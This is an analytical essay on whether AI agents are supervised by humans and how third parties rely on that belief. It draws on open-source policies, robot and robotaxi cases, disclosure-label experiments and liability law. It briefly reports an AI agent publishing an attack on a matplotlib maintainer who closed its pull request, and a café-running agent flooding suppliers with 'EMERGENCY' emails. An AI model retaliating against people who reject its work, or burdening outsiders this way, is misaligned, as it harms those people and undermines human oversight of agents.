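Agents that place orders can waste much more time per email. In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a café in Sweden and told it to run the business profitably and work out the operational details itself, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" asking to change or cancel the order. Suppliers can't just delete these emails, as Pike could with a thank-you note, because a real delivery may depend on them.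 Willison (2026) thought this was worse than the email to Pike, and argued that people running such experiments should stay in the loop for any action that affects outsiders.

### Requiring a human to read it first

Some open-source projects now require contributors to review AI-written work before submitting it. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted its rule after a rise in "nuisance contributions" made with AI during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything an AI has written before they ask anyone else to look at it. The rule covers comments, design proposals and security reports as well as code.

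LLVM calls a submission "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the submission is worth to the project. Contributors must label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about their work. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and nobody may use AI on problems reserved for beginners. The project's council approved one exception in advance, for a bot that maintains certain build files.

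According to It's FOSS, an early draft of the policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. The final version dropped that limit, which maintainers could have checked by counting lines, and instead spelled out the duty to review the work and answer questions about it. Maintainers can't see whether someone has read the code they submit.

The matplotlib case is evidence that maintainers can enforce such a rule against an agent that makes little effort to hide. Willison (2026) thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent. Shambaugh closed the pull request and kept the code out. But he could not stop the agent from publishing its attack on him elsewhere, and a maintainer who has read about his experience may hesitate before refusing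 a similar request from an agent.

The rule is much harder to enforce against someone who hides their use of AI, because the label depends on the contributor's honesty. Asking questions used to be a good test, because a person who had not read the code would struggle to explain it. Now a contributor can paste in an AI's answers, or tell an agent to handle comments by itself, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Even a contributor who truthfully says that they read the code may have missed the bug, as most of the doctors missed the errors in the AI's drafts.

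LLVM's policy does not require proof that a human read the work. A maintainer who suspects that nobody did can post a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the submission. The maintainer can also mark the submission as extractive and eventually ask moderators to lock the discussion. The policy describes a contribution's value as "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to the maintainers. In practice, they can reject careless work whether or not a human read it, but they might accept careful work from an unattended agent.

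Sometimes a maintainer can check the work itself instead. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change made by a compiler preserves what a program does. The maintainer can rely on that proof even if no human read the code. A charity that hears of Heifer's endorsement has no such tool, so someone there would have to write to Heifer to confirm it.

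## Do bystanders hold back because they think someone is in charge?

Unlike a charity or a maintainer that can question the message it received, a bystander often gets no message and has to judge from a machine's appearance whether anyone is looking after it. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped across a wheelchair ramp. A woman walking past sees its camera and the company's logo, and assumes that someone in a control room has already noticed. She may then walk on without phoning the company or finding someone to help her move the robot.

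Her assumption does little harm if it is true. Suppose five people walk past, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the robot if they think nobody is watching it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 67%. If believing in a supervisor cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 23%. If staff are watching and notice nine in ten such problems, the chance that they learn of the blocked ramp, by noticing it or from a report, is still 92%. If nobody is watching, that chance is only 23%, and the ramp probably stays blocked.

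### What the older psychology supports

The idea comes from research on emergencies that didn't involve machines. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The other voices were recordings, so the difference came from the students' belief that other people were there. The students who did nothing did not seem indifferent, and many were visibly upset.

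Applying this to a stalled robot takes some guesswork. The students imagined other students, who had no more duty to help than they did, whereas the woman at the ramp imagines someone whose job is to watch the robot. That might make her even more likely to leave the problem to that person. But a blocked ramp is much less alarming than a seizure, and she might have walked past it even if she thought no one was supervising the robot.

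### The police robot in Huntington Park

In June 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, began using a patrol robot leased from the company Knightscope. The robot, about five feet tall and marked "POLICE", followed a set route around a park. When a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pushed its emergency alert button, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). The robot told her to "step out of the way". She kept pushing the button, then crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face.

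When nothing happened, Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, dialled 911. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its route, pausing occasionally to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About 15 minutes after the call, when the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head left on a stretcher.

The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to Knightscope. Only Knightscope could see the robot's live video. NBC News does not report whether anyone at the company answered Guebara. Lozano said the robot was in a trial period and the police were still working out how to use it, adding, "That's why we're not advertising those features." The park had no signs about the robot for the same reason. But people could already infer from the word "POLICE" next to an emergency button that the police would answer. A sign telling people to call 911 instead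 would have been accurate from the first day.

Guebara tried to get help, but a false cue led her to the wrong place first, so her case is evidence of delay rather than inaction. It would have been worse if she had pressed the button once and left, confident that officers were coming.

Orlando Enrique, who worked at the park's snack bar, said many visitors liked the robot because it made them feel secure, and "They can leave their kids." If parents left their kids because they thought the police were watching, they were relying on video that the police could not see. This is one worker's impression, though, and one visitor was less sure. She asked reporters, "Who's guiding it?" and "Should I still call 911?"

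Knightscope had a reason to leave such questions open. Stacey Stephens, an executive at the company, confirmed that the robot deters crime partly because the public does not know what it can do. The uncertainty that may send a thief elsewhere may also lead someone who needs help to overestimate the robot. Knightscope could have reduced this problem by labeling the button with who answers it, without revealing to thieves what the cameras can see.

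### A person in the driver's seat

On the road, the most familiar sign of supervision is a person behind the wheel. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites official US advice that pedestrians should make eye contact with drivers to be sure they have been seen, and a field experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Eye contact can therefore show a pedestrian that the driver has noticed her and put some pressure on him to stop.

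When software is driving a car, eye contact with the person in the driver's seat doesn't show that the car has detected a pedestrian. That person might look straight at the pedestrian while the car relies entirely on its own sensors. Rothenbücher and colleagues warn that pedestrians could wrongly assume this person is driving.

In their own study, no driver was visible in the car. California then required a human in the driver's seat of any self-driving car on public roads, so they hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat. He could see out through dark fabric and steer with the bottom of the wheel. The team fitted an ordinary Volkswagen with sensors as props and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Over three days in early 2015, he drove it up to pedestrians at a campus crossing and among cyclists at a traffic circle. Cameras recorded 67 people, and the researchers interviewed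 30 of them.

Of the 30, 26 thought the car was driving itself and 24 had noticed that there was no driver. Only 2 of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it. Both met the car on the second day, when the driver deliberately stopped late and then briefly moved forward again, and both looked for a driver to sort out the confusion. Some others slowed down or hesitated, but most still crossed.

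People evidently did not need to see a human in charge before stepping in front of a car. The study did not include a visible driver for comparison, so it can't show how much one would have changed their behaviour. Students in Silicon Valley may also be unusually relaxed about self-driving cars. A Dutch study with 130 participants, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians did change their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver.

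The Stanford interviews suggest another reason people might not report a machine's faults. One pedestrian was upset that the car had crept forward, but said, "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". The researchers thought people made allowances because the car was still learning. Someone who makes such allowances might not complain even if they were certain nobody was supervising the car.

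### Who is watching a robotaxi

A robotaxi's driver's seat is often empty, so a bystander who thinks a human is in charge must assume that person is somewhere else. The companies do employ remote staff, but they do less than a bystander might expect. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer questions that a car sends them, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet that numbered 3,000 in February, or one for every 43 cars, though presumably not every car was on the road at once.

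Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its staff had never driven a car remotely. Some US employees could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done this only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Markey put similar questions to six other companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, found that remote staff generally advise the cars without steering or braking, although Tesla's can take over and drive at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

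A driverless car signals remote staff for help when its software detects that it is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed. It may send no signal if it has driven into wet concrete that the software classified as road, or is dragging a bicycle it never detected. Remote staff are least likely to be watching in these cases, so a call from a passer-by would help most. But she may not call if she assumes they have already seen the problem on the cameras. Waymo has a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, but someone or something has to alert that team first.

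Remote staff can also make mistakes, so bystanders can be right that a human is helping a car and still be no safer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff.

California requires self-driving cars to have a two-way device that lets emergency officials nearby talk to a remote human operator. According to the legislature's summary, the device is for officials, so an ordinary bystander may still have to find a phone number.

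### Turquoise lamps

Under one proposal, people could at least see when the person in the driver's seat is not driving. In 2019 SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, recommended lamps on the outside of a car that light up while its automated driving system is in control. It chose turquoise because other vehicle lights don't use the colour. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 480* (2025), an analysis of a bill to allow the lamps, explains that pedestrians who see them would know not to look for eye contact from the person behind the wheel.

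California now permits the lamps (California DMV, *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026*) but does not require them. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz, which sells a car that can drive itself in slow highway traffic, got permission to test them in California and Nevada. It may also test them throughout Germany until July 2028, according to EMobility+'s *Mercedes-Benz Becomes First Automaker Approved for Special Marker Lights for Automated Driving* (2025).

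International rules are still in draft. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September draft of a UN regulation, would require the lamps to come on automatically whenever the system is driving, though countries could still ban them. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, reports that Japan wants to finish the regulation quickly, while the European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the color turquoise.

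A lamp that signals automated driving, like an AI disclosure, shows that software is in control but not whether a remote worker is watching. It would correct pedestrians who mistake a passenger for the driver, but it would add little on a robotaxi with nobody in the front.

A turquoise lamp also becomes a false cue if cars that cannot drive themselves use it. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes cars in a Chinese shopping mall that had turquoise lights but only driver-support features, which need a human to pay attention throughout. A police officer who sees a man asleep behind the wheel of such a car might take the lamp to mean that the software is in charge and he is allowed to sleep, and so leave him alone. With few exceptions, Smith had not yet noticed privately owned cars with these lights on public roads, and he doubts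 that most people associate the colour with automation yet.

### Who wants labels, and who might abuse them

The public is much keener than experts on labelling self-driving cars. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) asked people whether they agreed with the statement "It must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself". Among the general public, 86% in the UK and 78% in the US agreed, compared with 46% of 80 experts. About three quarters of the experts worked on self-driving vehicles in some way, and the rest were interested observers. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and online forums, so the 46% is only a rough guide to expert opinion. The UK survey had 4,860 respondents, but it dates from late 2021, when few of them could have encountered a driverless car.

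One objection to labels is that people would use them to pick out cars they can bully. A driver might cut in front of a car with a turquoise lamp because he expects it to brake. SAE has acknowledged concerns that people would deliberately interfere with labelled cars to test them. Respondents in *A survey of UK public attitudes* expected human drivers, and to a lesser extent pedestrians, to take advantage of cautious self-driving vehicles. These are predictions rather than observed behaviour, although players in laboratory games have exploited cooperative AI partners.

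People do attack machines they recognise as automated. Vandals tipped over the Huntington Park robot when the police first deployed it, and a cyclist later deliberately rode into it. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty Waymo car. But both machines were recognisable without a lamp marking them as automated, so these attacks can't show how much harassment a lamp would add. The Stanford car had its label on the bonnet and doors, and people mostly photographed it or walked past. A better test would be to drive the same car along the same streets with its lamp on and with it off, and count how often other drivers cut in.

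### Telling belief from indifference and fear

The woman who walks past the robot on the ramp may believe that staff are dealing with it, or she may not care, or she may be afraid to touch it. One visitor to the Huntington Park robot asked, "Are we going to get in trouble if we touch it?" An observer across the street could not tell which of these reasons made the woman walk past.

To test whether bystanders hold back because they think someone is in charge, researchers could leave a robot in people's way, apparently stuck, with a phone number on its lid. On randomly chosen days, a sign would say that staff were watching it live, and on the other days it would say that nobody was. The phone number would stay the same so that reporting was equally easy. The researchers would record who moved the robot, who phoned and who asked someone else for help, then ask people what they had believed about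 the robot.

If people hold back because they believe someone is supervising the robot, fewer should act on days when the sign promises live monitoring, and the drop should be largest among those who believed the sign. Indifferent people would do equally little under both signs. Frightened people might avoid touching the robot on any day but still phone, since they could do that from a safe distance. Phone calls would also help identify people who worry about getting into trouble, because the promise of live monitoring could discourage them from touching the robot but should not stop them from reporting it.

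The researchers would need to count calls to the robot's company separately from requests for help from anyone else. Guebara pressed the button because she thought the police would answer, so believing that someone is supervising a robot can prompt people to contact that person. If the monitoring sign increased calls to the company but reduced other requests for help, people would be most at risk when nobody at the company answered.

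In 2016, Rothenbücher and colleagues suggested an experiment that could test this with cars. A hidden driver would sit on the right of a right-hand-drive car, while a passenger sat on the left, where Americans expect the driver to be, and read, ate or put on make-up. If pedestrians waited for the passenger to look up before crossing, they would be treating her as the person in charge.

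## How do people respond when told that an AI is, or is not, supervised?

The test proposed for the stalled robot would change only what people read on a sign about supervision. Researchers have run similar experiments with care plans, medical apps and news articles. Most measured trust, meaning how far people believed or accepted what the AI produced. Measuring trust calibration is harder because researchers must include both good and bad outputs and see whether people rely more on the good ones.

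### Saying that a human is involved

In 2021 Naomi Aoki published an experiment on the use of AI to help draw up individual nursing care plans in Japan. Aoki assured some respondents that a human was still in the decision loop. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, report that this assurance increased the proportion of respondents who trusted an AI-assisted plan more than one made without AI. Explaining the purpose of using AI made little difference. Aoki measured initial trust, before people had any experience of the system, so the result can't show whether the assurance would help anyone tell a good plan from a bad one.

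In a Dutch trial published in November 2026, Swain, Masic and colleagues showed 879 adults four results from a simulated app that assesses moles (*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*). Two supposedly came from AI alone and two from AI with a dermatologist working remotely. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 65.7 for AI alone and 76.9 with the dermatologist.

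Involving a dermatologist also affected what people intended to do. When AI alone rated a mole as low-risk, 45% of participants said they would ignore it or see a doctor only if it changed, compared with 57% when a dermatologist was involved. That is useful if the dermatologist really looked at the mole, because it saves doctors from needless appointments. But an app could presumably get the same response by naming a dermatologist who approves results without looking, and about 12 more people in every 100 would then put off seeing a doctor.

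The participants came from a hospital's patient panel and were in their early sixties on average. They were imagining a mole rather than worrying about one of their own. The app's results were simulated, so no result was right or wrong. The trial measured participants' trust and intentions, but not whether that trust matched the app's accuracy.

Telling people that a human was involved doesn't always reassure them. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people across two studies identical medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label included AI than when it named a doctor alone.

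This result is compatible with the Dutch trial, which did not test advice from a doctor alone. People may trust a doctor working with AI more than AI alone, but less than a doctor alone. Swain and colleagues cite another experiment that found this order. A patient who expected an AI to handle bookings alone may therefore be pleased to hear that a receptionist checks them, while a patient who expected the receptionist to handle them may be disappointed.

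The evidence on doctors who use AI is inconsistent. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors as less trustworthy if they used AI, even if only for administration. But *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites other experiments in which people accepted AI-assisted decisions about as readily as a doctor's own. Laux and colleagues describe a study outside medicine, by Kennedy and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to an expert's predictions about world events or reoffending if an algorithm had advised the expert.

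News disclosures that mention human review usually also describe what the AI did. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI use, or a detailed paragraph. The paragraph listed the AI's tasks, stated that humans had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed paragraph, although about two thirds of participants preferred it.

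The promise of human review did not prevent the fall, but it may not have caused it either, since participants might have been reacting to the list of the AI's tasks. Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source, and they did so more often after either kind of disclosure. The experiment did not compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether people checked the ones that needed it.

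People's responses may also depend on who did the checking. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, students trusted the "verified" label because they knew the checker from their tutorials. The study suggests that they might trust a label less if it named a stranger. It also warns that a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory, for example because the amount of AI material has outgrown the time available to check it. Students who trust their tutor could then rely on material that has barely been checked.

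### More trust without better calibration

Suppose two clinics use AI agents to tell patients how to prepare for an operation. Clinic A's agent gets 2 messages in 100 wrong, and Clinic B's gets 20 in 100 wrong. Patients have some sense of which clinic is more reliable, so they follow 60% of A's messages without checking them and 50% of B's. Both clinics then add the words "Reviewed by our staff", but the reviews happen in name only and the error rates stay the same. The share of messages that patients follow without checking rises by 20 percentage points at each clinic, to 80% for A and 70% for B.

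| | Wrong messages per 100 | Followed without checking, before and after the label | Wrong messages followed, before and after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2 | 60%, then 80% | 1.2, then 1.6 |
| Clinic B | 20 | 50%, then 70% | 10, then 14 |

A survey would find that the label increased trust equally at both clinics. But the share of messages that patients follow is still only 10 percentage points higher at Clinic A than at Clinic B, so patients are no better at telling which clinic to rely on. The label leads them to follow 0.4 more wrong messages per 100 at Clinic A and 4 more at Clinic B. If Clinic A alone had been able to use the label, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 30, and patients' trust would have been better calibrated.

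A label can also make calibration worse. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label. Only the label varied between groups, so the researchers could test whether it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones.

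| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged about 3.8 under every label. People who saw no label rated them about 1.4 points higher than comments with a fallacy, while people who thought a human was the main author rated them only about half a point higher. The latter group also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

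The label closest to a claim of supervision, "AI with human assistance", did not have this effect. Participants took it to mean that an AI came up with the ideas and a human refined them. Messages that look as if a person wrote them, such as the sales emails signed "Dan", seem to pose the greater danger. But Nahar and colleagues tested labels about authorship, and people might respond differently if told plainly that somebody had checked a message for errors.

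People who trust a supervised AI more are assuming that the supervisor improves the result. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this by making 292 participants the supervisors. They predicted students' maths scores after choosing advice from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the advice as it was, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in the predictions. But their adjustments tended to make the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones.

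These participants were principals rather than third parties, and most were students with no special skill at the task. A pharmacist checking an AI's dosage instructions would presumably do better. Still, the experiment shows that supervision can make an AI more attractive without making its results more accurate. Similarly, the doctors who missed errors in AI drafts still trusted the system.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that many studies find people are more comfortable with an AI if a human is involved, but that the evidence that the human reduces the risks is much weaker. The article suggests that people may expect a supervisor to do more than catch errors. A patient may assume that the doctor overseeing a diagnostic AI can explain its diagnosis or be persuaded to change it. The patient would be wrong if the doctor can't explain the output or has no authority to overrule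 it, even if the doctor reads every case carefully.

### Saying only that it is an AI

People who are told only that an AI was used may assume that no human supervised it. Prajod and colleagues describe a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed the lower ratings to readers taking the label to mean that an AI had worked entirely without human supervision.

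An accurate AI label may create a false belief. For example, a patient might read "AI assistant" and wrongly conclude that nobody has checked their appointment, when a receptionist has confirmed it. *More Human or More AI* (2026) argues that showing the human's contribution alongside the AI's could prevent this mistake. It also cites evidence that readers want to know about AI use even when a human has reviewed the result, so promising human review would not satisfy everyone who wants an AI label.

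In the best-known early experiment on AI disclosure, reported by Luo and colleagues in 2019, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, chatbots sold as well as proficient workers. Telling customers at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%. The offer was the same either way, so customers were evidently reacting to the caller. The experiment predates today's voice agents, and customers who are used to AI may react less strongly.

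More recently, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who admit to using AI for tasks ranging from communication to art are also trusted less. The effect was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers add that trust seems to fall even further if others find out about the AI use later. A landlord who expects tenants to find out would therefore do better to tell them, but one who thinks they never will has a reason to stay silent.

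Other experiments found smaller or narrower effects. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants thought less of a creator who seemed to have used AI, but did not judge the content differently. Participants in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found a nurse more credible than an AI, but cared more about whether the advice seemed intuitive. Intuition could also mislead them, since correct medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

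At least one experiment found that an AI label made people worse at judging which information to trust. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports on a study in which more than 400 people judged science posts on social media. The label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. Average trust might not show this effect, because the rise for false posts could cancel out the fall for true ones.

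### What a missing label suggests

Labelling some items can also change how people judge the others. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without a warning, a result known as the implied truth effect. Readers may assume that a headline without a warning has passed a fact-check, when it may not have been checked yet. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the other headlines by about 0.01.

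Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then said whether they thought the events in the pictures had really happened.

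Either label lowered belief in a labelled image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When people saw labels on some images, their belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which was small enough to be chance. The study was too small to show that these two rises differed, so it remains unclear whether partial labelling makes people more likely to believe the AI images left unlabelled.

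Larger experiments support the general effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reported two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims in posts, apparently because people confused a question about the image with one about the facts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that false claims next to human-made images seemed more credible when other images carried AI labels.

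These experiments concerned images, but the same reasoning could apply to messages. If people take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody is supervising, they may assume that someone is supervising when the label is missing. The tenant in Raleigh may have assumed this when an email lacked the usual AI label. A label for supervised messages should have the opposite effect, because customers who know that a company marks some replies "checked by our staff" have a reason to be more careful with the rest.

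Pennycook and colleagues also tried adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines, and this removed the implied truth effect. Readers could no longer assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check, because those that had passed were labeled. A company might similarly label both the messages its staff had checked and those they had not, so that customers would know that the status of any unlabeled message was unknown.

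### Taking advantage of a machine

People may also treat an agent differently depending on whether a human seems to be behind it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI. In a typical game, both players do well if they cooperate, but one can do even better by taking advantage of the other's cooperation.

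Participants cooperated less with the AI than with humans, although they expected both to cooperate equally. Distrust can't explain this, because people who exploit a partner's cooperation are relying on the partner to cooperate. Participants cooperated less only when doing so served their own interests, so they were not simply hostile to machines. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents.

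The games compared an AI with a human, not a supervised AI with an unsupervised one. In a real sale, an agent usually has a principal who loses money if someone cheats the agent. Suppose a man selling a bicycle to a buyer's agent considers hiding a cracked frame. He might be more honest if he thought the buyer was reading the messages, because he would feel guilty or because she might ask about the frame. If he thinks nobody is reading them, he may more easily forget that a person will ride the bicycle.

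If people do behave better when they believe an AI is supervised, principals have another reason to claim supervision falsely, because counterparties might offer their agents fairer terms. An honest seller would lose nothing, since he would have offered those terms anyway.

### Separating supervision from the claim

None of these experiments varied real and claimed supervision separately while measuring how much third parties relied on the result. Swain and colleagues varied claimed supervision with no real diagnosis at stake. Sele and Chugunova varied whether a human could really intervene, but they studied the supervisors rather than third parties.

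An experiment could vary both whether a person checks an AI agent's messages and whether recipients are told that someone has. Suppose the agent arranges deliveries. A trained employee would read a random half of its messages and correct any errors before the agent sent them. Separately, a random half of all the messages would carry the statement "A member of staff has checked this message". Recipients could act on a message immediately or spend a few minutes checking it against the original order, and they would lose money if they acted on a wrong one.

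Suppose the agent gets 10 messages in 100 wrong and the employee catches half of the errors. Recipients act without checking on 80% of the messages that carry the statement and 50% of those that don't. The number of wrong messages they act on, out of every 100 sent, would then be:

| | With the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| An employee checks | 4 | 2.5 |
| Nobody checks | 8 | 5 |

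With these numbers, falsely telling people that a human supervises the AI increases the errors they act on from 5 to 8. Even a true statement reduces the benefit of supervision, because recipients become less careful. Checking the messages without telling recipients cuts the errors from 5 to 2.5, while checking them and telling recipients cuts the errors only to 4. Telling them does save them effort, since they check 20 messages in 100 instead of 50. That is worth the extra errors if an error means a late parcel, but probably not if it means the wrong medicine.

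The researchers would also need to record which messages people chose to check. If recipients can notice signs of real supervision, such as fewer contradictions, they should rely more on the checked messages even without the statement. A third version of the message could state that nobody had checked it, to test whether this makes people more careful than not mentioning checking.

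## Who bears the loss when a third party relied on a false cue?

Someone who acts on a wrong message can lose money or a home, and a court then has to decide whether that person or the agent's principal should bear the loss. Few legal rules depend directly on whether a human was supervising. Courts usually consider what the principal did to make the message believable and whether the third party was reasonable to believe it. A principal therefore can't usually avoid the loss by showing that nobody read the message before it was sent. The third party usually has to prove more than her own belief that somebody had read it.

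### A promise the agent had no permission to make

Suppose a landlord privately tells a new leasing clerk never to grant rent extensions, and the clerk grants one anyway. The clerk's promise can still bind the landlord under the rule of apparent authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires that the tenant reasonably believe the clerk has authority and that this belief be traceable to something the landlord said or did. Putting the clerk behind a desk marked "Leasing office" may be enough, but the clerk's own claim to have permission is not, because otherwise anyone could bind a stranger by claiming to represent him.

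By the same logic, an AI agent's statement that its owner has approved a deal would count for little by itself, while the official email account the owner gave it would count for a lot. The size of the promise matters too. A tenant could reasonably believe that a clerk may allow two more weeks to pay, but not that the clerk may forgive a year's rent.

Software complicates the rule because an agent in the legal sense must be a person or an organisation. The *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot be an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the people or companies in the position of principal.

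A court could still apply apparent authority by analogy, treating the AI agent like the clerk. Or it could treat the agent as a tool and the message as the landlord's own, like a letter he had printed. The landlord then couldn't object that the agent had exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority of its own. He would have to argue that the message was a mistake.

Both approaches would usually give the same answer. They could differ if a man tells an agent to compare car prices, and it opens a free email account and agrees to buy a car. Apparent authority would fail because the seller can't point to anything the man did that suggested he had authorised a purchase. The other approach could still bind him because he started the program that sent the message.

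### Contracts that no human read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if no human on its side knew about the terms. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". A company therefore can't avoid a contract merely because its staff never saw it, though whether the messages amounted to a contract at all still depends on other law.

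UETA's rule on errors mainly protects the person dealing with the machine. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel it if she promptly reports the mistake, follows reasonable instructions about returning the goods and has not benefited from them. A company whose program makes the mistake has no matching right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The rule covers only errors "made by the individual", so it might not help a customer whose own AI agent made the same mistake.

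The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this test, a shopper who gets an airline's agent to sell her a seat for one dollar would probably lose, while a tenant who gets a plausible two-week extension probably would not.

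### Wrong information from an official source

Many third parties rely on an agent's statement about a rule rather than on a promise. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and the airline then refused a partial refund.

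Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

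Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The airline's best argument was that the correct policy was on a page one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

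The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada did not depend on whether Moffatt thought a person had checked the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and human review is only one way to do that. A customer could still use a lack of supervision to help prove carelessness, even if she had never considered whether the chatbot was supervised.

Moffatt carries limited weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind any court, and Air Canada supplied little evidence, not even an explanation of how its chatbot worked. Many courts also limit negligent misrepresentation to statements about existing facts. The false claim that Cursor had a single-device policy would qualify, but a promise to wait for the rent might not.

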